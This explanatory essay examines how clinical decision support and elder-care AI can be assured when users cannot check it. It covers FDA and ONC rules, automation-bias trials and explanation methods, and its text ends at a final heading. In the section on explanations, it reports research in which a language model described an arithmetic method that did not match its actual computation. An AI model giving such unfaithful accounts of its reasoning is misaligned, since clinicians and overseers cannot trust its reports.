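# Assurance of AI in clinical decision support and elder care when users cannot check it

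## What the systems do and what their users cannot check

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Developers have worked on it since the 1970s, and much of it now uses machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past records instead of a programmer writing them. Elder care now uses similar software, such as fall sensors, voice assistants and scoring tools that determine how much help a person gets at home. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,451 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of responding physicians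 said they used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries.

Most people who act on these outputs, or live with the results, cannot test them. They can rely instead on assurance. Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can examine, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Four systems and the people around them

Patients on a general ward often show signs of trouble hours before a crisis, so many hospitals run a program that looks for those signs in the electronic record. One such program, the Epic Deterioration Index from the American records company Epic Systems, predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. When the score crosses a threshold, a nurse checks on the patient or a rapid response team comes to the bedside (*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* calls this the "efferent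 limb" of the system). If the program misses a case, the patient suffers the consequences. A false alarm takes up staff time and can harm the patient too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary tests, unneeded antimicrobials and avoidable transfers to intensive care among the effects of false positives.

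A language model, a program that learns from text and writes answers in prose, advises the clinician more directly. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gives its clinicians one called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) says that clinicians review its output and make all the decisions. In the United States the best-known product is OpenEvidence, which answers typed medical questions with a summary and links to papers. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that counted 703,265 active clinicians on OpenEvidence in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024. OpenEvidence supplied the data, and three of its employees are co-authors of the study. The clinician acts on the answer, and the patient bears the consequences if it is wrong. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes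 go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* notes that patients often don't know a model had any part in the decision.

In a care home, a fall sensor infers from movement that a resident has fallen and alerts the care worker on shift. If it sends no alert after a fall, the resident lies on the floor until someone happens to come by.

The last system is used away from the bedside, to set funding for home care. An assessor enters answers about an older person's needs, and a scoring tool converts them into a funding level, as in Australia. An agency then pays that amount. If the score is too low, the older person gets too few hours of help, and relatives make up the difference if there are any. No sudden event such as a cardiac arrest or a fall reveals the error, so it can go on for years.

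### Where the opacity comes from

Opacity here means a user's inability to find out why a system gave an output or how often such outputs are wrong. These are two separate kinds of ignorance, with at least five causes.

Complexity is the best-known obstacle to checking these systems. A large neural network combines its inputs through millions of numerical weights. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that an engineer could in principle write down every step of such a program, but no human could follow the result.

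When a system is protected by trade secrecy, the vendor knows the formula or the training data, but a contract keeps that information from the hospital. Byrd (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, found that one commercial index predicted deterioration only modestly well and unevenly across demographic groups, and asked for more openness about the data behind it. Even staff trained in statistics would be no better off without that information.

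Some users also lack the training to check a system's output. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* (Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the US government's profile of home health and personal care aides, which lists a high-school diploma, no previous experience and short training on the job. Nobody has taught these workers what a false negative is. Physicians are better placed, but perhaps less than one would think. In the OpenEvidence data, about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. People look things up in the areas they know least, where they are also least able to spot a wrong answer.

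Even users who are able to check a system's output may not have time to do so. Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 93 scores per patient at the University of Michigan. A nurse could in principle open the chart behind any one score, but will not do so for all of them, because ward nurses divide their attention among many patients, as *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* notes.

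Finally, many users never learn the outcome. An emergency physician admits a patient and moves on to the next one. Even when the outcome is known, it may not show whether the system was right. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, that single case cannot show whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Some errors cannot be seen in any single case. Conteh and colleagues describe a finding by the physician and health researcher Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors that a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, which made them less likely to get extra care. No patient could have discovered this from their own score, and probably no doctor could have from a morning's clinic, because it took a comparison across thousands of records.

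These obstacles are worth separating because they have different remedies. An on-screen explanation might help with complexity, but not if the nurse has no time to read it. Emergency physicians would still not know what happened to their earlier patients if the formula were published, although that would end the secrecy.

Cognitive impairment makes this worse because it can leave users unable to notice or report a fault at all. Fetterolf and colleagues describe an imagined but ordinary case in which Isaiah, an eighty-year-old with dementia who lives alone, uses a voice assistant to play music. His son, who lives in another state, reads the device's log and feels reassured when his father has talked to it a good deal. Isaiah does not understand that anyone is monitoring him, and the paid carer who visits three times a week has no access to the log. If the device stops registering his voice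 correctly, or the son draws the wrong conclusion from the log, Isaiah can't object to an inference he doesn't know about, and the carer can't check the log against how he seems in person. Manufacturers of most consumer products can rely on complaints as a crude warning of faults, but in a case like this there may be no complaints.

### Simple rules can be just as opaque

Users may be unable to check even a simple model. The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest methods of statistical prediction. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A student could do the calculation by hand, but the model was proprietary, so the clinicians who received its alerts could not. Wong and colleagues note that several outside evaluations found it poor both at separating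 septic patients from others and at estimating patients' risk. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it, and according to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

Even when a rule is public, its users can be unable to tell how often it is wrong. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) assigns points to vital signs such as heart rate and breathing rate and adds them up. A total of seven or more should bring the rapid response team. Any nurse can see why a patient scored eight, but not how often an eight is a false alarm on that ward. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that the current version, used across the National Health Service in England, produces many false positives. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*,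 say that NEWS lacks consistent evidence of improving outcomes, though they run a rival system at their own hospital and so have an interest in making this argument.

So simplicity doesn't let users know how reliable a tool is, and it doesn't predict reliability either. Edelson, Krumholz, Rhodes and co-authors (2024) ran six warning scores on the same ward patients at seven hospitals in and around New Haven. According to Yale New Haven Health (2024), the most accurate was eCART, the only one of the six to use advanced machine learning. But plain NEWS beat the other two commercial AI products, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index. A nurse who knew only which tools were "AI" and which were sums on a chart could not have guessed that ranking without the comparison.

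### Assurance, and what people mistake for it

Doctors' repeated use of a tool shows that they trust it, but doesn't establish that it is safe. OpenEvidence (2026) argued in a press release that this repeated choice is "the most demanding metric" of a tool's quality, and that a physician knows within a handful of queries whether an AI is good enough. About 90% of one month's active users queried OpenEvidence's tool again the next month. A doctor can spot a terrible tool in a handful of queries, but can't distinguish a good one from one that gives a dangerous answer once in fifty times. If a fraction *p* of answers contains a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one answer in fifty is seriously wrong, a doctor who asks five questions and checks every answer perfectly still has a 90% chance of finding no serious error (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). To be 95% confident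 that the error rate is below 1%, the same doctor would need about 300 answers in a row without a serious error, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The average active user sends 39.5 queries a month, so this would take more than seven months of checking every answer, and the company may well have changed the model by then.

Transparency means disclosing the formula, the training data or the sources behind an answer. It often makes assurance possible, because outsiders need something to examine. But NEWS is as transparent as a clinical tool can be, and whether it helps patients is still disputed.

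Accuracy is the property most easily confused with assurance. An accuracy figure is always measured on particular patients, over a particular period, and with a particular definition of the event. The usual figure for these alerts is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but Patel and colleagues got 0.65 when they pooled the outside evaluations. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only in 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered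 a blood culture. Its predictions had largely reflected the doctors' own suspicions, so the 87% figure, even if correct, was of little use to a doctor who had not yet thought of sepsis.

Accuracy also doesn't measure what people do with the output, and even an accurate alert can't help a patient if nobody responds to it. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023.

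The definition of assurance mentions a stated use because evidence that a system is safe for one use does not show that it is safe for another. The same sepsis score might be safe enough as a prompt to take another look at a patient but quite unsafe as a reason to withhold antibiotics.

### From opacity to the need for assurance

The argument that someone has to provide this evidence is short:

1. A user who cannot check an output must either rely on it or ignore it.
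2. Some outputs are wrong.
3. Wrong outputs that people rely on cause harm.
4. Nobody else reliably catches them.
5. So someone other than the user must supply the check.

Clinicians have options between relying on a system and ignoring it. They can treat an alert as a nudge, or click through to the papers that OpenEvidence cites, as one emergency physician described doing to NBC News. Clicking through is a partial check. It can show that a paper doesn't support the answer, but it is much less likely to show that the model left out a more important paper. Relying partly on an output requires some idea of how much weight it deserves, which depends on how often such outputs are wrong, and the user doesn't know that. A user who cannot check therefore has no sound basis for deciding how much to rely on the system. People tend to drift towards relying too much, a tendency known as automation bias.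 Ignoring the system isn't a safe default either, because the user would then ignore correct alarms as well as false ones.

Some outputs are wrong. In the New Haven data tabulated by Patel and colleagues, a threshold of 41 on the Epic Deterioration Index caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of the alarms were correct. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the share of correct alarms to 14%, but the program then caught only a quarter of the patients who deteriorated. Hospitals can choose how to trade missed patients against false alarms, but they can't reduce both by moving the threshold.

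The premise about harm is true in aggregate but false in most single cases. A false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. Serious harm comes from misses, when staff take the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well, and from repeated false alarms, which gradually slow staff's responses to later ones. The total harm is much less certain than the error rates, because error rates can be calculated from hospital records, while attributing a death to an unhelpful score requires knowing what the staff would otherwise have done.

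The argument depends most on whether anyone else catches the errors, which is an empirical question. If regulators or hospitals already did, the conclusion would be true but uninteresting. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School, said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. Conteh and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of AI governance, with an emphasis on US hospitals, and found little continuous monitoring after deployment and frequent mismatches between approval and real-world performance. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. This evidence mainly concerns American hospitals, and there is less of it for elder care. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes most AI tools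 in long-term care as pilots and says the data used to train them underrepresent older adults.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion holds only if the care provider keeps the system in use, rather than switching it off, and nobody can equip the user to check it. Better training or good explanations might enable some users to check, at least where the obstacle is complexity or lack of training. But they won't tell an emergency physician what happened to patients who have moved on, or restore Isaiah's ability to notice that something is wrong.

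### The comparison with drugs

The most serious objection comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked with black boxes. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, an essay that opposes black-box AI, fairly presents his argument that physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. London also argues more broadly that theories of mechanism in medicine are often wrong, and that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory held that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed otherwise. By this reasoning, opacity is no more a reason to worry about an algorithm than it is to refuse lithium.

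London's argument is a strong one against requiring every medical AI to be explainable, but it does almost nothing to weaken the case for assurance and may even strengthen it. Patients who take lithium cannot check it themselves, so they rely on the people who ran the trials, published the results and watched for side effects. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises London's view as being that accuracy supported by empirical evidence matters most. Not knowing why a system gives an answer is tolerable if somebody has established how often its answers are correct. If Cohen is right, no regulator has asked how often that is for most medical AI.

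It is still unclear whether trials would be good enough for software, which can change after testing, whereas a tablet's composition is fixed. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) distinguishes locked systems, whose algorithm does not change after training, from adaptive ones, which keep changing as new data arrive. He expects future decision support to be adaptive, in which case last year's trial tested a different version from the one in use today. Even a locked system, he adds, may later draw on new kinds of data. He also argues that success in a population does not prove benefit for the individual patient, but this argument is weaker because it applies equally to lithium.

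The dependence on setting is better documented than the self-modifying software. Cohen argues that doctors can largely characterise in advance how people's responses to an aspirin or a statin will differ, whereas the performance of an AI system depends on the staffing, training and resources of the hospital around it. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those matched settings, the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 13% to 26%. Each site had tuned the model on its own past records before switching it on, so strictly speaking these were four different programs. Tuning does not explain all the variation, because the older version, which predates that option, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at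 the same four sites.

Blackman and Veerapen reply on London's behalf that doctors already ask whether their patient resembles the people in a drug trial, and could ask the same about the data behind an algorithm without needing an explanation of its output. They're right that doctors could ask this, but the check works only if the vendor publishes a description of the data, and it catches only differences between patients. In one of the cases they quote from the literature, a program for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but struggled in a hospital in Thailand because poor lighting made many of the images ungradable. A table of patients' ages and ethnicities would not have helped anyone foresee that problem.

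*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues that a medical AI is more like a radiography machine than a drug, because only specialists may operate the machine, and they have to control the ways it can fail. This comparison seems more accurate for a language model in a clinic, but it is little help to a care worker with a fall sensor, who isn't a specialist and won't become one.

If the setting matters this much, one national trial per product is not enough, and each hospital has to test what it installs. People at large hospital systems told Cohen that properly vetting one complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many cannot pay that. The Biden administration's answer was "assurance labs", private organisations that would vet algorithms to agreed standards for everyone. The Trump administration has signalled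 that it dislikes this approach but has not fully said what would replace it. In the meantime, the cheapest check available is review by the clinician who already reads the output.

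## Review of a recommendation by the clinician

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, on condition that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Manufacturers of exempt software don't have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include clearance before sale, so the clinician's review in effect replaces the agency's.

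### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
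4. Its purpose is to let that professional review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA reads the criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It isn't binding, but it shows manufacturers which products the agency intends to focus on. Under the guidance, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so a program that analyses them is a device. The FDA accepts software that recommends a ranked list of treatments, but not software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.

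Most of the difficulty lies in the last criterion, independent review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, its users and the patients it is for. It should also list the inputs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. A plain-language description of development and validation should cover the general method, the data (so that clinicians can judge whether those patients resemble their own) and the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance was untested or varied widely. With each output, the clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if any input was missing, corrupted or unexpected. These recommendations apply even when the algorithm is complex or proprietary. The FDA also wants manufacturers to avoid information overload, which will be difficult given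 how much information it recommends they provide.

One of the FDA's worked examples shows how demanding this requirement is as written. A hypothetical program reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor. The manufacturer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and reports summary results. The labelling states the program's purpose and its intended users and patients, and the doctor has plenty of time. The FDA would still call the program a device because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it uses, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables drove the recommendation.

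### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendation. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go without FDA oversight, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, or that monitors hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, is also a device. By that reading, ward alerts like those described earlier are devices however well their manufacturers document them, though this doesn't mean that the FDA has reviewed any particular one.

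The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because nothing prompted the user). It says urgency makes both worse. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA supports this with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. Cooley is right that the citation is old, but newer medical evidence partly supports the FDA.

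The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, already ruled out the exemption for urgent decisions. The FDA has only moved this point from the third criterion to the fourth, and according to another law firm, Covington, it still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical". The larger change is for software that gives only one option. In 2022 the FDA expected a list of options. It now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change is sensible in one respect, since padding a list with bad options helped nobody. But a list shows the clinician that there are alternatives, and the FDA hasn't defined how a manufacturer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

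Covington also notes that the agency has not explained how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods that a manufacturer might disclose.

Software that advises patients or caregivers does not qualify for the exemption. A program that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take is therefore a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. The FDA's definition of a health professional requires a licence, registration or certificate. It excludes a daughter who manages her father's medicines and a home aide without any of these credentials. This is consistent with the exemption's assumption that the user has the training to review the recommendation.

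### The disclosure rule and its repeal

A separate rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health-record software, made some of this information compulsory. According to Healthcare Dive, the Biden administration introduced the rule in 2023 and it took effect at the start of 2025. Developers who supplied predictive tools with certified software had to manage the tools' risks and provide "source attributes", often called a model card. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that these were meant to show health-care organisations how a tool was developed, trained and validated. The rule reached almost every hospital, since 99% reported having a certified record system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification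 Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep it. ONC made concessions on many other parts of the proposal, but its final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties from 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that they may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. Hospitals that want the information will often have to negotiate for it.

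Part of ONC's reasoning is that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. Developers have an interest in reporting this, but it is easy to believe. It seems a weak reason for repeal, because the natural reader of a model card is the committee that decides whether to install a tool, and the hospitals' own association wanted to keep it. It is a much stronger argument against relying on review at the bedside because, if the developers are right, most clinicians didn't look at information that the FDA considers useful for independent review.

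### From reading a recommendation to catching its errors

The FDA's criterion concerns what the manufacturer intends and supplies so that clinicians can review a recommendation. Manufacturers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but nobody has to show that clinicians do use it in practice. A clinician who does review a recommendation may still agree with a wrong one. To measure how often that happens, researchers have to know which recommendations are wrong, so they usually insert the errors themselves.

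Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

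Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the altered group's recommendations contained errors, the gap on those cases was presumably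 larger.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, and neither figure shows how the same doctors would have done without advice. Some of the gap therefore comes from doctors missing the help of right advice, rather than from wrong advice harming their accuracy. Other studies do have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Jabbour and colleagues also found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

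### An experiment with the sources on screen

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the kind of review the FDA has in mind. In this experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. They had to judge whether each source supported the model's answer before they could keep or change their own, so they had to look at the basis of the recommendation.

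Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's recommendations, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones changed to wrong ones. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. In those cases, 23 of 25 answers stayed correct if no source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 did if a source seemed to support it.

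Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had apparent support. The wrong answers that came with a plausible source may have been to harder questions. Still, the doctors had read the sources and drawn the wrong conclusion from them, which suggests a limit of review that more reading would not fix.

Whether such advice helps on balance depends on how often the system is wrong. These figures allow a rough calculation, assuming that the system is right with probability *s* and that its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. Doctors start out wrong 29.2% of the time and accept a correction 64.3% of the time, so the advice corrects about 0.292 × 0.643 × *s* of all answers. They start out right 70.8% of the time and follow wrong advice 35.4% of the time, so the advice turns about 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − *s*) of all answers from right to wrong. The two amounts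 are equal when *s* is about 0.57. The doctors' accuracy would rise by about ten percentage points with a system that is right 80% of the time, and fall by about three with one that is right half the time.

This is one reason to be careful with trials in which half of the advice is wrong. They show that doctors miss errors, but not that a good system does harm overall. The calculation also shows why clinical review can't replace measuring *s*, since the right amount of trust depends on *s*.

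*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives mixed support to the FDA's concern about urgency. In this experiment, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the advice 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. This rate isn't comparable with the dermatology figure because the total includes the many assessments in which the advice was correct or the expert already agreed with it. Time pressure did not change the rate, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had lost too many data points to test this difference formally, so the finding is suggestive at best.

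### What the clinician knows and the software doesn't

The main reason to keep a clinician in the process is that clinicians may know things that are not in the record. A nurse may know that a patient's heart is racing because he has just walked back from the bathroom. A doctor may know that a patient would refuse the operation that the software recommends. Some systems also depend on clinicians' judgement. As described earlier, much of the first Epic sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from suspicions that doctors already had.

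Trials of language models seem to be evidence against this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 that gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. So physicians who could have copied the model's better answers often didn't, which is the opposite error to automation bias. Everett and colleagues (2026) later tested a collaborative system with 70 clinicians, who saw the AI's assessment either before or after giving their own. Clinicians did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the collaboration again did not automatically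 do better than the AI alone.

Clinicians are supposed to have the advantage of knowing the patient, but a written case removes it. Somebody has already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided what to write down, so the clinician and the model start with the same facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence uses written cases. These trials are good evidence that clinicians are poor at judging a model's reasoning from the text in front of them, but they provide very little evidence about what clinicians contribute by knowing the patient.

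### Price's argument

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks policymakers ask far too much of this review. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that the burden is heavy and that research shows clinicians are poorly prepared for it.

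Price's argument begins with doctors' limited knowledge of AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts his example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was built but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. Price expects medical schools to close some of the gap in general knowledge about AI. That would make doctors more alert to this kind of fault, but probably wouldn't let them find it, because a doctor with one X-ray and one output has nothing to compare them with. In the Pakistani trial, training didn't protect physicians from planted errors either, though the trial had no untrained group and so couldn't show whether the training helped.

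Price's argument about workload is stronger. Hospitals with little money are often the most rushed. They are also the least able to test software locally, so they rely on their clinicians to check its recommendations. That check is therefore likely to be weakest where patients depend on it most. The tumour-cell experiment offers some support, because errors under time pressure were larger, though no more frequent.

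The experiments may understate automation bias. Their participants met an error in 30% to 50% of the later or altered cases, often enough to make an attentive doctor suspicious. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, warns that a system can be wrong so rarely that clinicians stop looking and miss the few errors that occur. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A more accurate system would do less harm in total, but clinicians might miss a larger share of its errors.

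In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and institutional support. In the long term, he wants manufacturers to prove that their systems work with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of their output. The short-term proposal fits the evidence well. A hospital could ask a nurse whether the inputs are right and whether anything about the patient makes the recommendation unsuitable, and stop expecting her to judge the algorithm. The long-term proposal depends on testing that nobody has yet done for most products. It would also need another way to supply the facts that only a person at the bedside notices.

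### Changing the interface

Designers might also make the review easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users to form accurate expectations of a system's performance. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this in a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

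That is a useful gain, and apparently more than the training achieved. Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice, another common idea, did not stop some of the dermatologists and tumour-cell experts from abandoning correct answers.

The researchers computed the traffic light from the average rating of three other language models, so the physicians were relying on a second set of outputs that they couldn't check. Those models were judging errors that people had planted. Different language models may well make the same mistakes without anyone planting them, in which case the light would be green when the physician most needed a warning. A hospital that wanted to use the light would first have to test it on errors that its system makes naturally.

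## Explanations of individual outputs

In the FDA's mammogram example, the doctor could not tell which variables drove the recommendation. An explanation of an individual output should identify the variables behind one patient's recommendation, whereas a model card describes the whole system. Developers can produce such explanations in three ways, which differ in how much a clinician can trust them.

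### Where the explanation comes from

Some models are simple enough to read. With the NEWS warning score, for example, the list of points is the calculation. Small decision trees and short regression formulas can also be read directly.

According to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, many of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised use models too complex for people to follow how they reach an output. Developers explain these outputs by running a second program afterwards. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. Another method, SHAP, divides the prediction among the inputs. For images, a saliency map colours the areas that most influenced the output. These methods simplify the model and can misrepresent it. LIME's results, for example, can change with the way the program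 alters the record, according to *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review that covers AI in heart care for cancer patients.

A language model can write out its reasons, often as a "chain of thought" that precedes the answer. It generates these reasons word by word, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation matched the problem to a stored pattern for numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked for the method, the model's answer described only the digit-by-digit addition taught in school.

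An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the output. Barez and colleagues break this down into four conditions: each stated reason must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasons, no important factor may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition fits awkwardly because, as they acknowledge, a model that reasons badly could still describe that reasoning faithfully. A readable model like NEWS is automatically faithful, but someone has to test whether the other two kinds are.

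### A risk score with its contributions

Suppose a program predicts the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care within a day. The average patient's risk is 4%, but one patient scores 24%. Beside the score, the screen shows two bars, one adding 9 percentage points for breathing rate and the other adding 11 for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen. The average and the two bars add up to the prediction (4 + 9 + 11 = 24).

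SHAP gets these bars by running the model with some readings replaced by typical values:

| Patient's own readings supplied | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Breathing rate only | 8% |
| Lactate only | 10% |
| Both | 24% |

Adding the breathing rate first raises the risk by 4 points (from 4% to 8%). Adding it after lactate raises the risk by 14 points (from 10% to 24%), so the average is 9. The same calculation for lactate gives 6 and 16, which average 11. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so software often estimates the averages.

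A nurse can infer from the bars that these two readings pushed the score above average. She can check both in a few minutes, which is useful because the blood sample, for example, may have stood too long before the laboratory analysed it.

She can't infer from the bars that 24% is correct, because they add up to the prediction whatever it is. If the model had wrongly predicted 60%, they would have added up to 60%. She also can't reliably subtract a bar to work out what the model would predict if that reading were typical. If the lactate result was wrong and the true value was typical, she might subtract its 11 points and expect 13%, but the model would predict 8%. This is because the two readings together raise the predicted risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits the extra risk equally between their bars.

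The bars also do not show what is making the patient ill. A large contribution means that an input influenced the model. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may wrongly assume that the input also caused the disease. If the model also used doctors' orders for blood cultures, such an order might get a large bar, because doctors order cultures for patients who worry them. Cancelling the order would lower the score but would not help the patient.

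### Explanations beside wrong advice

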